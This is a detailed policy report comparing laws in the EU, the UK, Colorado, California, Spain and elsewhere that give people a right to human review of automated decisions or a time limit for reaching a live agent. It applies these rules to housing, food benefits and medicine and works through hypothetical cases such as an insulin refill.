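In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender her score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, since the agency would have no obligations to her because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

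The same reasoning could apply to a tenant screening company whose score largely determines who gets a flat. The applicant could then demand human intervention from the company that holds the mistaken record, as well as from the landlord. But whether the ruling applies depends on how heavily the landlord relied on the score, which is hard for the applicant to prove.

Unlike most of the American texts, the GDPR sets a deadline for responding to requests. An organisation must tell the person within one month what it has done about a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests. Someone who gets no answer can complain to a data protection authority, go to court or claim compensation. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

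In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

### The United Kingdom's revision

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine alone without having to qualify for one of the old exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, and these may apply to decisions about medication.

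The safeguards are broader than before in one respect, because they no longer depend on which exception the organisation uses. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it, so the law should still apply when a clerk approves every result without reading it.

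The Act sets no limit on how long someone can wait for human review. Since June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days, which gives some idea of how quickly they might respond.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and lists certain uses as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as welfare and public healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes credit scoring, as well as risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. It does not name tenant screening, but a screening system that scores applicants' creditworthiness could be covered.

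Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output, stop the system and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. These duties do not give the people affected by a decision a right to human review.

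Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives someone harmed by a high-risk system the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It sets no deadline and does not require anyone to reconsider the result. A person who wants the decision changed has to use Article 22 of the GDPR, an ordinary appeal or the courts.

Most of this is not yet in effect. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), EU bodies reached a political agreement on postponement in May 2026. It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the duties the Commission wanted to delay.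 The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in service.

### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad AI law in the United States in 2024 and repealed it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. According to Goodwin, the new law drops many of the original's procedural duties, including impact assessments. It keeps a right to human review and defines that right more fully than the other laws do.

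The right applies after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms. Software must have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output affected the result and was more than a trivial factor. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's, which requires a decision to be based "solely" on automated processing, so the law may still cover a landlord who reads a screening score and then decides for themselves. The law applies to renting or buying a home, health care, insurance, and public benefits, including renewals.

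The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must know enough about the system to understand its limits, look at the relevant evidence and not just the system's output, and not default to that output. The deployer must meet these requirements only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

In August the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that explained this phrase with an example about rent. A property company's software rates a tenant as unlikely to pay, so the company does not renew the lease. The tenant finds that the software counted violations that the company had already cleared them of. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence, because checking that the software worked properly would not help when it had the wrong information. Housing is a basic human need, so the draft presumed that the review was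 reasonable unless the company could prove that the review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

The draft contrasted this with the case of a shopper refused a store credit card, where the reviewer could stop after confirming that the software had worked as intended. The draft also barred AI from assisting in the review and required reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible.

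The attorney general adopted revised rules on November 19, 2026, but they are not yet final. A deployer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The Act itself does not include these deadlines.

Colorado's law is weakest for medicine. It exempts most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers, hospitals, pharmacies and Medicaid. The exemption does not cover health-care providers operating from outside Colorado, so a mail-order pharmacy in another state might still have to provide human review. Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate rules on algorithms also count as complying with this law.

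Colorado's law covers public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is debatable whether that describes a state agency deciding a SNAP case. A company running an automated system for the agency under contract would fit the definition more easily.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so people who never get their review cannot sue under it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but until 2030 a deployer usually gets 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

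The AI company xAI challenged the original law, and in April 2026 a federal court paused even that enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state. National Law Review argues that the new law removes the basis for many of xAI's claims, but Staney reports that the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a delay of at least a year after the final rules. The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The objection is fair, and tenants cannot plan around such a promise either. As an alternative to the delay, the Chamber suggested phasing in the duties, with human review among the first.

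### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, issued by the state's privacy regulator under the California Consumer Privacy Act, also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to businesses that the act covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), which are mainly larger companies and firms that trade in personal data. The act does not cover state agencies, non-profit organisations or many small landlords.

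The rules apply more narrowly than Colorado's. They cover software only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision about matters such as housing, health care, employment or lending. They do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. The regulator's earlier draft also covered access to essential goods, such as groceries and medicine, but it removed that category before adopting the rules.

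A business covered by the rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. The business chooses which to offer, so a tenant may get a human before the decision or only afterwards. The general deadline for answering consumer requests under the state's privacy rules is 45 days, which the business can extend to 90. The regulator and the state attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals have no right to sue over them.

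### Canada's directive and Utah's prescription pilot

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, has bound federal departments since 2019. Before using a system to make or support a decision about someone, a department completes a questionnaire that rates the likely impact from level I to level IV. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

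This requirement involves a human from the start, whereas Colorado and the GDPR provide one only after a person complains, so it also helps people who would never have appealed. The directive also requires departments to explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them, but it relies on existing appeals and sets no limit on how long people wait to reach a human. It does not apply to the provinces, which run most social assistance and public drug plans.

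In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its rules to allow this. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can act alone. After that, the software must pass a case to a doctor whenever its assessment is uncertain or it detects a safety problem.

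For many patients this could be faster than relying on a right to a human, because routine renewals no longer have to wait for one. But the software does not escalate errors it fails to detect, such as a misread patient record, so patients also need a way to ask for a clinician who will answer before their tablets run out.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Who is covered | What the human must do | Time limit | Remedy |
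|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Blueprint (2022), never binding | System failure, error or a wish to contest or opt out | Any system that affects rights, opportunities or access | Consider the problem, fix it and undo its effects | Immediate if time-critical | None |
| M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 in 2025 | A high-impact AI decision with negative effects | Federal agencies | Review the decision and allow an appeal, when appropriate | "Timely" | Agency must stop non-compliant AI; no individual rights |
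| USDA's SNAP memo (2025), guidance | A state's plan to automate | State SNAP agencies | Make decisions that need judgement | None for reaching a person | Federal supervision; existing SNAP hearings |
| GDPR Article 22, in force | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Public and private bodies | Intervene and hear the person's challenge | One month, or three if extended | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation, fines |
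| UK Act of 2025, in force | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Public and private bodies | Intervene and hear the person's challenge | None specific to human intervention | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation, fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties postponed | Use of a listed high-risk system | Developers and deployers | Oversee the system; explain a decision on request | None for the explanation | Complaint to a regulator, fines |
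| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | An adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Deployers doing business in the state, with wide health exemptions | Reconsider the evidence, with power to override | 10 days to confirm, 45 to finish, under rules not yet final | Attorney general only; enforcement paused |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | A significant decision with little or no human involvement | Businesses under the state privacy act | Hear an appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | 45 days, or 90 if extended | Regulator and attorney general |
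| Canada's directive, in force | Use of automation in an administrative decision | Federal departments | Make the final decision at the higher impact levels | None | Existing appeals and courts |
| Utah's pilot, announced January 2026 | Uncertainty or a safety concern in a renewal | One company's patients | Take over the renewal | Set by the pilot's terms, not by statute | State supervision |

### Whether the rules leave speed undefined

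The GDPR and the Colorado and California laws all set deadlines. These deadlines are a problem because they come from data protection practice, where the usual request is for a copy of a file and a month is a reasonable time to find it.

Colorado's deadlines can leave a tenant waiting 75 days after a decision for a review. A deployer has 30 days to send the notice explaining how to ask for one, and a tenant who asks on the day the notice arrives may then wait another 45. By then the landlord has probably let the flat to someone else. If the law did cover a SNAP case, a person receiving the average benefit of $188.30 a month could lose about $470 in that time.

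The deadlines also do not guarantee a conversation. Colorado's August draft required an online link for requests and either a postal address or a toll-free number. Someone with the knowledge to handle requests had to monitor these channels, but nobody had to answer the phone, so a person confused by the form might have had no one to ask. California's AB 1609 sets a time limit in minutes for reaching a live agent, but it does not require anyone to reconsider a decision.

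It can be reasonable to leave "timely" undefined. A reviewer who has to read the evidence, examine the software and perhaps have it audited cannot do so during a phone call, and a very short deadline would encourage them to accept the automated decision. The right speed also depends on the service. Under the Blueprint's approach, each organisation judges what is timely for its own system and publishes its waiting times, which would require faster review from a pharmacy than from a scholarship office. But someone needs to check that judgement, and M-25-21 kept the word "timely" without the published waiting times.

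Another way to deal with slow reviews is to prevent harm while they continue. Colorado's August draft would have required deployers, where possible, to suspend an adverse outcome until they had corrected the wrong data. A tenant whose lease stays in place can wait 45 days without serious harm. Suspension does much less for a new applicant, who has no lease or benefit to preserve.

The event that triggers a right to human review may matter even more than the deadline. Nearly all these rights begin when there is a decision to review. Denise Davis in Missouri needed help earlier, when the phone system kept disconnecting her before she could have her interview. Colorado's law excludes "customer service triage" and "administrative routing" unless they materially influence access to the service. Under that law, Davis could have argued that the routing software did so because it determined whether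 she got an interview, and the state could have replied that it was only managing a queue.

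## Laws that set a time limit for reaching a person

A separate group of laws, mostly consumer protection laws, regulates the phone call or chat itself, whether or not anyone has made a decision. These laws could help people in Denise Davis's position, but only if they cover the organisation those people are calling.

California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, is the most relevant of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), and companies must comply from January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes the main duty as trying to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or calling back. The callback option makes the law much weaker than a 15-minute limit.

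### What AB 1609 requires

The final text, available with all earlier versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It defines a customer as a person whose account address is in California. This test is simple to apply to someone with an insurance policy, but less clear for someone who has only enquired about a flat and has no account.

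The March version of the bill covered only companies that offered a customer service chatbot, but since April it has covered large companies whether or not they use AI. Without that change, the bill might not have applied to Zbur's four-hour call, which inspired it.

A company that uses a chatbot must not present it as a human. If a reasonable person would probably think the chatbot is human, the company must disclose that it is a machine.

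The company must also give customers a simple way to ask for an agent on every platform where it provides customer service. A system meets this requirement if it responds to "commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections, or verbal requests". Until August the bill also required the feature to be "clear and conspicuous", but legislators removed those words. A phone system that never mentions agents might therefore comply if it transfers callers who say "agent", which favours people who already know to ask.

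Once a customer asks, the company must make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect them to an agent within 15 minutes of the request, or
- give them a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, when an agent will call or connect with them.

The company can choose between them. If a patient asks an insurer for an agent at 4 p.m. on a Friday, and the insurer's customer service is closed at weekends, an appointment at 3 p.m. on Monday, almost three days later, would probably comply. The law makes no exception for urgent calls.

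After an agent answers, the company must make a good faith effort not to leave the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. It is unclear whether the hour includes the first wait or restarts when the customer has to call back. The patient who needed seizure drugs and was passed between an insurer's departments day after day might never have reached the limit on any one call.

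These duties apply during regular business hours, which the law bases on the company's normal customer service hours. The definition refers to ten hours a day over five days, or eight hours a day over seven. The time limit does not apply to emails, web contact forms or voicemail.

A "good faith effort" is defined as using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A 40-minute wait is therefore not necessarily a violation, because the company can point to its staffing plan and forecasts. The company also has a defence if the cause of the delay was unforeseen and beyond its reasonable control, or was an emergency such as an IT outage. The good-faith qualification does not apply to the duty to provide a way of asking for an agent, so that duty may be the easiest part to enforce.

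Only public prosecutors can bring a case, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

A large private company that copied Missouri's phone system would have to change it to comply with AB 1609. The company could still disconnect a caller who had asked for an agent, but only after making a good faith effort to book an appointment. Under that rule, Davis would have ended her first call with a scheduled callback, which might have been enough for her to complete her interview.

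### From five minutes to fifteen

As announced in January, the bill promised a live representative within five minutes, by phone or online chat (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored it. Legislators then amended the bill six times, and most of the changes loosened the requirements on companies.

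| Version, 2026 | Time to reach an agent | Appointment instead | Limits on holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | 5 minutes | Not provided for | 5 minutes at a time, 10 in total |
| April 14 | Good faith effort within 15 minutes | If the customer wants one | 15 minutes at a time, an hour in total |
| June 10 | The same | At the company's option, within an hour or in the first hour of the next business day | The same |
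| June 25 | The same | At the company's option, within one business day | The same, with the 15 minutes counted once an agent has answered |
| August 20, final | The same, with a call-back option for pharmacies | Within one business day | The same |

The March version drew objections from business groups and free-market advocates. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) accepted that reaching a human can be difficult but called the time limits too rigid. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that rushed agents would make mistakes. It also objected to requiring online companies to set up phone lines, because checking a caller's identity can require documents that are easier to upload.

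In April the bill's backers conceded most of this. They tripled the time limit, added the good-faith standard and dropped the duty to create a phone line. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) said that requiring only a good-faith effort significantly reduced the burden of compliance.

The coalition stayed opposed. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026) welcomed one deletion but objected that the latest amendments used new, undefined terms, including "online chatbot customer service platform". That objection was reasonable, and the final text still defines "online customer service platforms" but does not use the phrase in any of its duties.

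The appointment clause changed more than the time limit, whose increase from five minutes to fifteen got the headlines. In the April version, customers who did not want to wait could choose an appointment. The June 10 version gave that choice to the company, though the call still had to come within about an hour of opening time. The June 25 amendments extended that limit to one business day. They also removed the duty to tell customers how long they were likely to wait, which would have helped someone with few phone minutes decide whether to stay on the line.

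California legislators also removed the attorney general's power to write regulations from AB 1609. Colorado's attorney general used such a power to explain "commercially reasonable". The similar phrase in AB 1609 will probably stay vague until a prosecutor takes a company to court.

One of the August amendments could make companies harder to reach by phone. A business that has no telephone customer service on a set date does not have to start one if customers can promptly reach an agent another way. Legislators moved that date from January 1, 2026, to January 1, 2027, so a company that closed its phone line during 2026 could now qualify. That would hurt people who depend on the phone, even if the company's live chat met the 15-minute limit.

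It is hard to say what time limit would have been right. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once. Only 16 percent of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. Most respondents would thus find 15 minutes too long, but people wait longer when they have to, as callers to Missouri's interview line did.

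The Senate passed the final bill 29 to 9 on August 30, and the Assembly agreed 58 to 18 the next day.

### Food: a right to a human for takeaway orders

AB 1609 covers private businesses, so it doesn't help someone trying to reach a food-benefit office. In California, county welfare departments handle applications for CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP, and a county could run its phone lines as Missouri did without breaking this law.

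Hiring a large private contractor to answer the phones would probably not change that. The law defines services as those the customer pays or will pay for, and people applying for food benefits do not pay the contractor. IBM meets the revenue threshold, but an arrangement like the one it had in Indiana would probably still fall outside the law.

Californians who order restaurant food have more protection than those whose food benefits do not arrive, who have to rely on the older rules for SNAP. *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026) explains that AB 578, which has applied to food delivery platforms since January 1, 2026, requires them to provide access to a human when automation cannot resolve the problem. The law also entitles customers to a refund to their original payment method instead of app credit. AB 1609 will also cover large supermarket chains, but the help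 they must provide concerns the groceries they sell.

### Medicine: pharmacies, insurers and hospitals

Legislators added the pharmacy clause on August 20, eleven days before the final vote. If section 1707.2 of California's pharmacy regulations applies to a large business, the clause lets that business comply by returning a phone call within one business hour.

Section 1707.2, the state's rule on pharmacists' duty to consult, requires a pharmacist to talk to any patient who asks and to advise any patient collecting a drug for the first time. If the patient is not present, for example because the pharmacy mails the drug, the pharmacy must provide a phone number for a pharmacist who has ready access to the patient's record. The pharmacist must be available within an average of ten minutes, unless the pharmacy schedules a return call within one business hour. The return-call option in AB 1609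 evidently comes from this rule.

In some ways the older rule is better for patients. It has no revenue threshold, so it also covers a small independent pharmacy, and the person who comes to the phone has professional training and the patient's record. AB 1609 requires only an employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service. The new law leaves existing duties in place, so the ten-minute average for delivered prescriptions still applies. However, an average allows some very long waits, and the older rule is about advice on the medicine, so a patient whose refill is held up by an insurance code may need somebody else.

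The call-back clause gives a pharmacy chain a way to comply without naming an exact time. It does not set a stricter limit for medicine, because the chain can still offer an appointment within one business day instead. The clause refers to the business rather than its pharmacy calls, so a supermarket chain with pharmacies could argue that it may return calls about grocery deliveries on the same terms. "Business hour" is also undefined, so if someone runs out of tablets half an hour before the pharmacy closes, the hour might not end until the next morning.

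AB 1609 may help patients most when they deal with large private health insurers, which have no specific exemption. Insurers' trade associations opposed the bill. A member whose prior authorization request has stalled will be able to ask for a human agent and expect to be connected or given an appointment, but the bill doesn't require that the agent be able to approve the drug.

Members of Medicaid plans are in a weaker position. California pays private companies to run much of its Medicaid programme, and most members pay no premium. The text is unclear on whether these members are buying a service, so an insurer could argue that they are not. The state's poorest patients would then lack the right to an agent that customers with private policies have.

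Hospitals got a wide exemption. The June 10 version excused only non-profit general hospitals, but the final law also exempts for-profit, psychiatric and special hospitals. It excludes their communications on nearly every subject a patient would call about, including appointments, referrals, billing, insurance, follow-up care and prior authorization.

The hospital exemption does not cover insurers, which decide prior authorization requests. But these requests often stall because the insurer needs a record or code from the hospital. The insurer's agent can tell the patient within 15 minutes what is missing, but the patient may then wait hours to reach the hospital department that has it.

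AB 1609 also exempts phone lines meant only for communication between businesses. Insurers commonly have separate lines for doctors and pharmacists, who often dispute refused claims for patients. When a pharmacist calls one of those lines for a customer at the counter, the law sets no limit on the wait.

### Rent: large landlords and exempt screening companies

Few landlords take in $500 million a year. At an average rent of $2,500 a month, a company would need to rent out nearly 17,000 homes to reach that threshold. A handful of national companies, such as Equity Residential and Invitation Homes, exceed it, but most tenants rent from someone far below it. A covered landlord might also argue that a lease is neither a good nor a service, although this would be harder to argue for the repairs and payment portal that come with the lease.

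Some tenants of small landlords may be able to use the law against the company that runs the rent portal. If that company is a large payment firm and charges the tenant a fee for each payment, the tenant is arguably its customer. This would help a tenant whose payment went to the wrong account, if the firm's agent could trace it.

The exemption for consumer reporting agencies matters more for people looking for a home, because it generally covers tenant-screening companies. It was added to the bill on June 25 and uses the definition in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports. Unlike the hospital exemption, it applies whatever the call is about. The bill therefore sets no limit on how long a covered screening company of any size can keep callers on hold.

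An applicant whose report contains a stranger's eviction can reach one of the landlord's agents fairly quickly if the landlord is one of the few large companies AB 1609 covers. But the agent will probably refer the applicant to the screening company, since it holds the record, and AB 1609 does not require that company to answer.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act normally entitles someone who disputes an item in a report to an investigation within 30 days, by which time the flat will usually have been rented to someone else. The act also requires the nationwide credit bureaus to have a toll-free number with staff available during business hours, but it sets no maximum wait. The phone-line requirement does not cover most tenant-screening companies.

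### Spain's three-minute rule

The laws and proposals outside AB 1609 differ most in whether they set a time limit at all.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who owes the duty | What it promises | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Signed; applies from January 1, 2027 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million, with exemptions | An agent or an appointment | 15 minutes, or one business day |
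| California pharmacy consultation rule | In force | Pharmacies | A pharmacist by phone when the patient is not present | 10 minutes on average, or a call back within one business hour |
| California AB 578 | In force since January 2026 | Food delivery platforms | A human when automation cannot resolve the problem | None comparable to AB 1609's |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force; companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt | Basic services and large companies | An answered call and human service | 3 minutes for 95 percent of calls |
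| EU directive on distance financial services | National rules apply from June 2026 | Financial firms using online tools | Human intervention on request | None |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Proposed | Companies with call centres | Transfer to a US call centre on request | None in the committee's summary |

Spain has the most ambitious limit. Its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), took effect on December 28, 2025. Companies must answer 95 percent of customer service calls in under three minutes, according to *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (Qué!, 2026). The law gave them a year to adapt, and *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) notes that this period ends on December 28, 2026, so there is no full year of results to show whether companies can meet the target.

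The Spanish law covers more companies than California's. It applies to water, gas and electricity suppliers, passenger transport, postal services, electronic communications and financial services. It also covers large companies in any sector, according to *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), a circular from CAEB, the Balearic employers' confederation. *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, by the certification firm Kiwa, lists the thresholds for these companies as 250 staff, €50 million in annual turnover and €43 million in total assets. The turnover figure is roughly a tenth of California's revenue threshold, so many more landlords and insurers could be covered. Kiwa also lists human service as compulsory.

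Companies cannot avoid the Spanish law by outsourcing their phone lines, even to another country. But where a sector has its own customer service rules, those take priority and the general law covers only what they leave out, according to Confianza Online's *Guía sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela*. A tenant or patient may therefore have to work out which rules apply before knowing how quickly the company had to answer.

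Spain's target applies to a company's calls as a whole, while AB 1609's duty applies to each customer who asks for an agent. A company that receives 100,000 calls in a month can meet the Spanish target and still leave 5,000 people waiting longer than three minutes, and the target doesn't limit how long those people wait. The slow calls are unlikely to be spread evenly over the month. If rent is due on the first, most of a landlord's slow calls will probably come that morning, when tenants most need an answer.

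A percentage is easier to check, however, because an inspector can compare it with the company's call records. Someone enforcing AB 1609 has to show that the company's standards were not commercially reasonable. Judge Harpool's cancelled target for waits in Missouri was also a percentage, but it applied to a food-benefit agency, while the laws in Spain and California apply to companies.

### European rights to a human without a clock

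Since June 19, 2026, EU customers buying financial services online or by phone have had the right to request and obtain human intervention if the firm uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated advice. The right comes from Directive 2023/2673, which revised the rules on financial contracts made at a distance. It applies before the customer signs the contract, and afterward only "in justified cases". The firm must provide the help in the same language as the information it gave before the contract.

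The directive covers banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. For medicine, the main example is private health insurance bought online. A shopper who cannot tell whether a policy covers a drug can ask for a person to explain. A member whose insurer later refuses to pay for the drug would have to show that the request for a person was justified, because the contract has already been signed. The right does not cover ordinary leases or welfare claims.

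EU directives take effect through national law. Ireland, like the other member states, had until December 19, 2025 to write the directive's rules into its own legislation, and an Irish customer who cannot get past a chatbot would rely on the Irish rules in a dispute. The directive does not set a time limit for the human to respond. If a firm took two days to ring back, the customer would have to argue that this was too slow to count as human intervention.

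Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not depend on an automated decision, so a customer who is merely confused by the website can use it. That makes it closer to AB 1609, although this right is meant to help people understand a contract and is strongest before they have anything to lose.

For other purchases, EU law focuses on how customers can contact a company. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by Germany's federation of consumer organisations that Amazon, which offered a call-back service and online chat, made its phone number hard to find. The court held that the consumer rights rules of the time did not require every online seller to have a phone line. Sellers could use other methods, including chat, if customers could contact them quickly and communicate efficiently.

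That test could help a customer who gets the same irrelevant answer from a chatbot five times, since that is not efficient communication. But the court was deciding which channels a company must offer. It did not rule on whether software could do all the answering, and it did not define "quickly" in minutes. The EU has since changed the rules so that sellers must generally give a phone number and an email address before a distance sale, but this requirement sets no time limit for answering calls.

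### The US federal proposal

Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill, in 2025. According to California's Senate Judiciary Committee, it would require call-centre agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI and, if the customer asks, to transfer the contact to a call centre in the United States. The committee wrote in June 2026 that such federal efforts had so far been unsuccessful.

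The bill is partly meant to keep jobs in the country, so the transfers it provides for would not always help callers. Moving a call from an overseas agent to an American one does not help if the first agent could have solved the problem, and the caller may have to queue again. A transfer would help a person stuck with an AI agent that could not understand a question about a prescription. Both kinds of transfer depend on adequate staffing, and without a response-time limit, a caller with a right to be transferred could still spend four hours on hold.

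## How fast a person must answer when food, medicine or housing is at stake

The customer service laws in California and Spain set one time limit for every kind of call, so a patient without insulin can wait as long as a customer with a late parcel. For critical needs, the limit can instead be calculated backward from when the harm would occur. Help has to arrive before the food or medicine runs out, or before the landlord can act on the missing rent, so the time allowed for answering the phone is what remains after subtracting the time needed for the other steps.

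### Adding up the wait

Help arrives in time if

R + D + S < H

R is the time it takes to reach a person who can fix the problem, D is the time that person needs to decide, and S is the restoration time. H is the time until the harm. R and H both start when the person first asks for help. Rearranging the terms gives the longest acceptable response time:

R < H − D − S

If deciding and restoring together take longer than H, R would have to be negative, so no response-time limit will prevent the harm. The organisation then has to decide or restore faster, or postpone the harm with a stopgap such as a few days' supply of the drug.

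R includes every transfer and repeat call until the person reaches someone with the power to act, so R does not end when an operator who can only read the file picks up. H includes nights and weekends, when the people who could help may not be at work.

Average times are a poor guide here. Suppose each of the three stages finishes on time for 95 percent of people. If delays are independent across stages, only about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) get through all three on time.

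The three cases below are hypothetical, and the times in them are assumptions except where a law or an agency's policy sets them.

### Hypothetical case 1: two days of insulin left

At 4 p.m. on a Friday, a woman with type 1 diabetes tries to refill her insulin. Her insurer's software rejects the claim because her prior authorization has expired. She has 48 hours of insulin left. Someone with her condition can become dangerously ill within a day of going without it, so the moment she runs out counts as the harm in this case.

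The insurer takes 24 hours to decide. Getting her medication can then take up to 16 more hours, because the approval may arrive just as the pharmacy closes for 12 hours, and she needs about four hours after it reopens to get the prescription filled and collect it.

R < 48 − 24 − 16 = 8 hours

If the insurer's phone line is closed until 9 a.m. on Monday, she cannot reach anyone for 65 hours, and her insulin runs out 17 hours before the line opens.

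Since 1991, federal Medicaid law has let a state require prior authorization for a drug only if its system responds to requests within 24 hours, by phone or another form of telecommunication. The statute, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *Payment for Covered Outpatient Drugs*, also requires the system to provide at least a 72-hour supply in an emergency, except for some kinds of drugs that states may exclude from coverage.

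The emergency supply is the more useful protection, because the 24-hour response does not have to be an approval or come from a human. Three extra days of insulin raise H from 48 to 120 hours, so R can be as long as 80 hours. The woman can then wait for the line to open on Monday, although she would again be too late if Monday were a public holiday.

She also doesn't need to reach the insurer to get the emergency supply. North Carolina Medicaid's *72-Hour Emergency Supply Available for Pharmacy Prior Authorization Drugs* (2026) tells pharmacists to enter a code on the claim that makes the software skip the prior authorization check. At Superior HealthPlan, a Medicaid insurer, the pharmacist can dispense the supply if the plan has not responded within 24 hours, or if the prescriber's office is closed and the pharmacist considers the situation an emergency. Superior HealthPlan's *72-Hour Supplies*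 (2022) counts a situation as an emergency if the patient's health may worsen within 72 hours without the drug. The pharmacist at the counter can therefore authorize the supply, so D is a few minutes.

The emergency supply solves only an authorization problem. It would not have helped Marie Noon, whom Michigan's system wrongly denied Medicaid, because she had no coverage for the pharmacy to bill.

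Medicare's private drug plans have deadlines but no rule in the same form. A plan has 24 hours to decide an expedited request and 72 hours to decide a standard one, according to *Coverage Determinations*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Even if someone takes the woman's call immediately, her insulin will run out before the standard deadline. The expedited deadline leaves her the eight hours calculated above.

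If she needs an exception, such as coverage of a drug that is not on the plan's list, the plan's response period doesn't begin until it receives a supporting statement from her prescriber. The plan can therefore meet its deadline even if she waits all weekend for her doctor's office to open. Limiting only the insurer's response time would not fix this, because she also has to reach the doctor.

If a Medicare drug plan misses the expedited deadline, its silence counts as a denial, and the plan must send the case to an independent reviewer within another 24 hours, according to FindLaw's *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited coverage determinations* (2025). This rule stops a plan from delaying indefinitely, but it is too slow for this patient, whose insulin will have run out by the time the reviewer has to receive her case, 48 hours after her request.

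If the plan refuses her request and she wins an expedited appeal to the same plan, it must authorize or provide the drug within 72 hours of receiving the appeal (*How a Part D plan sponsor must effectuate expedited redeterminations or reconsiderations*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This deadline is better designed than most because it covers the decision and at least part of the work of restoring her access to the drug. A plan that only had to decide within 72 hours could take several more days to update its pharmacy system.

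Since January 2026, federal rules (CMS, 2024) have required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and Medicaid insurers to decide urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. A request is urgent if delay could "seriously jeopardize" the patient's life, health or ability to function, according to the National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025). The deadlines exclude drugs, so they could cover an insulin pump but not a refill of insulin.

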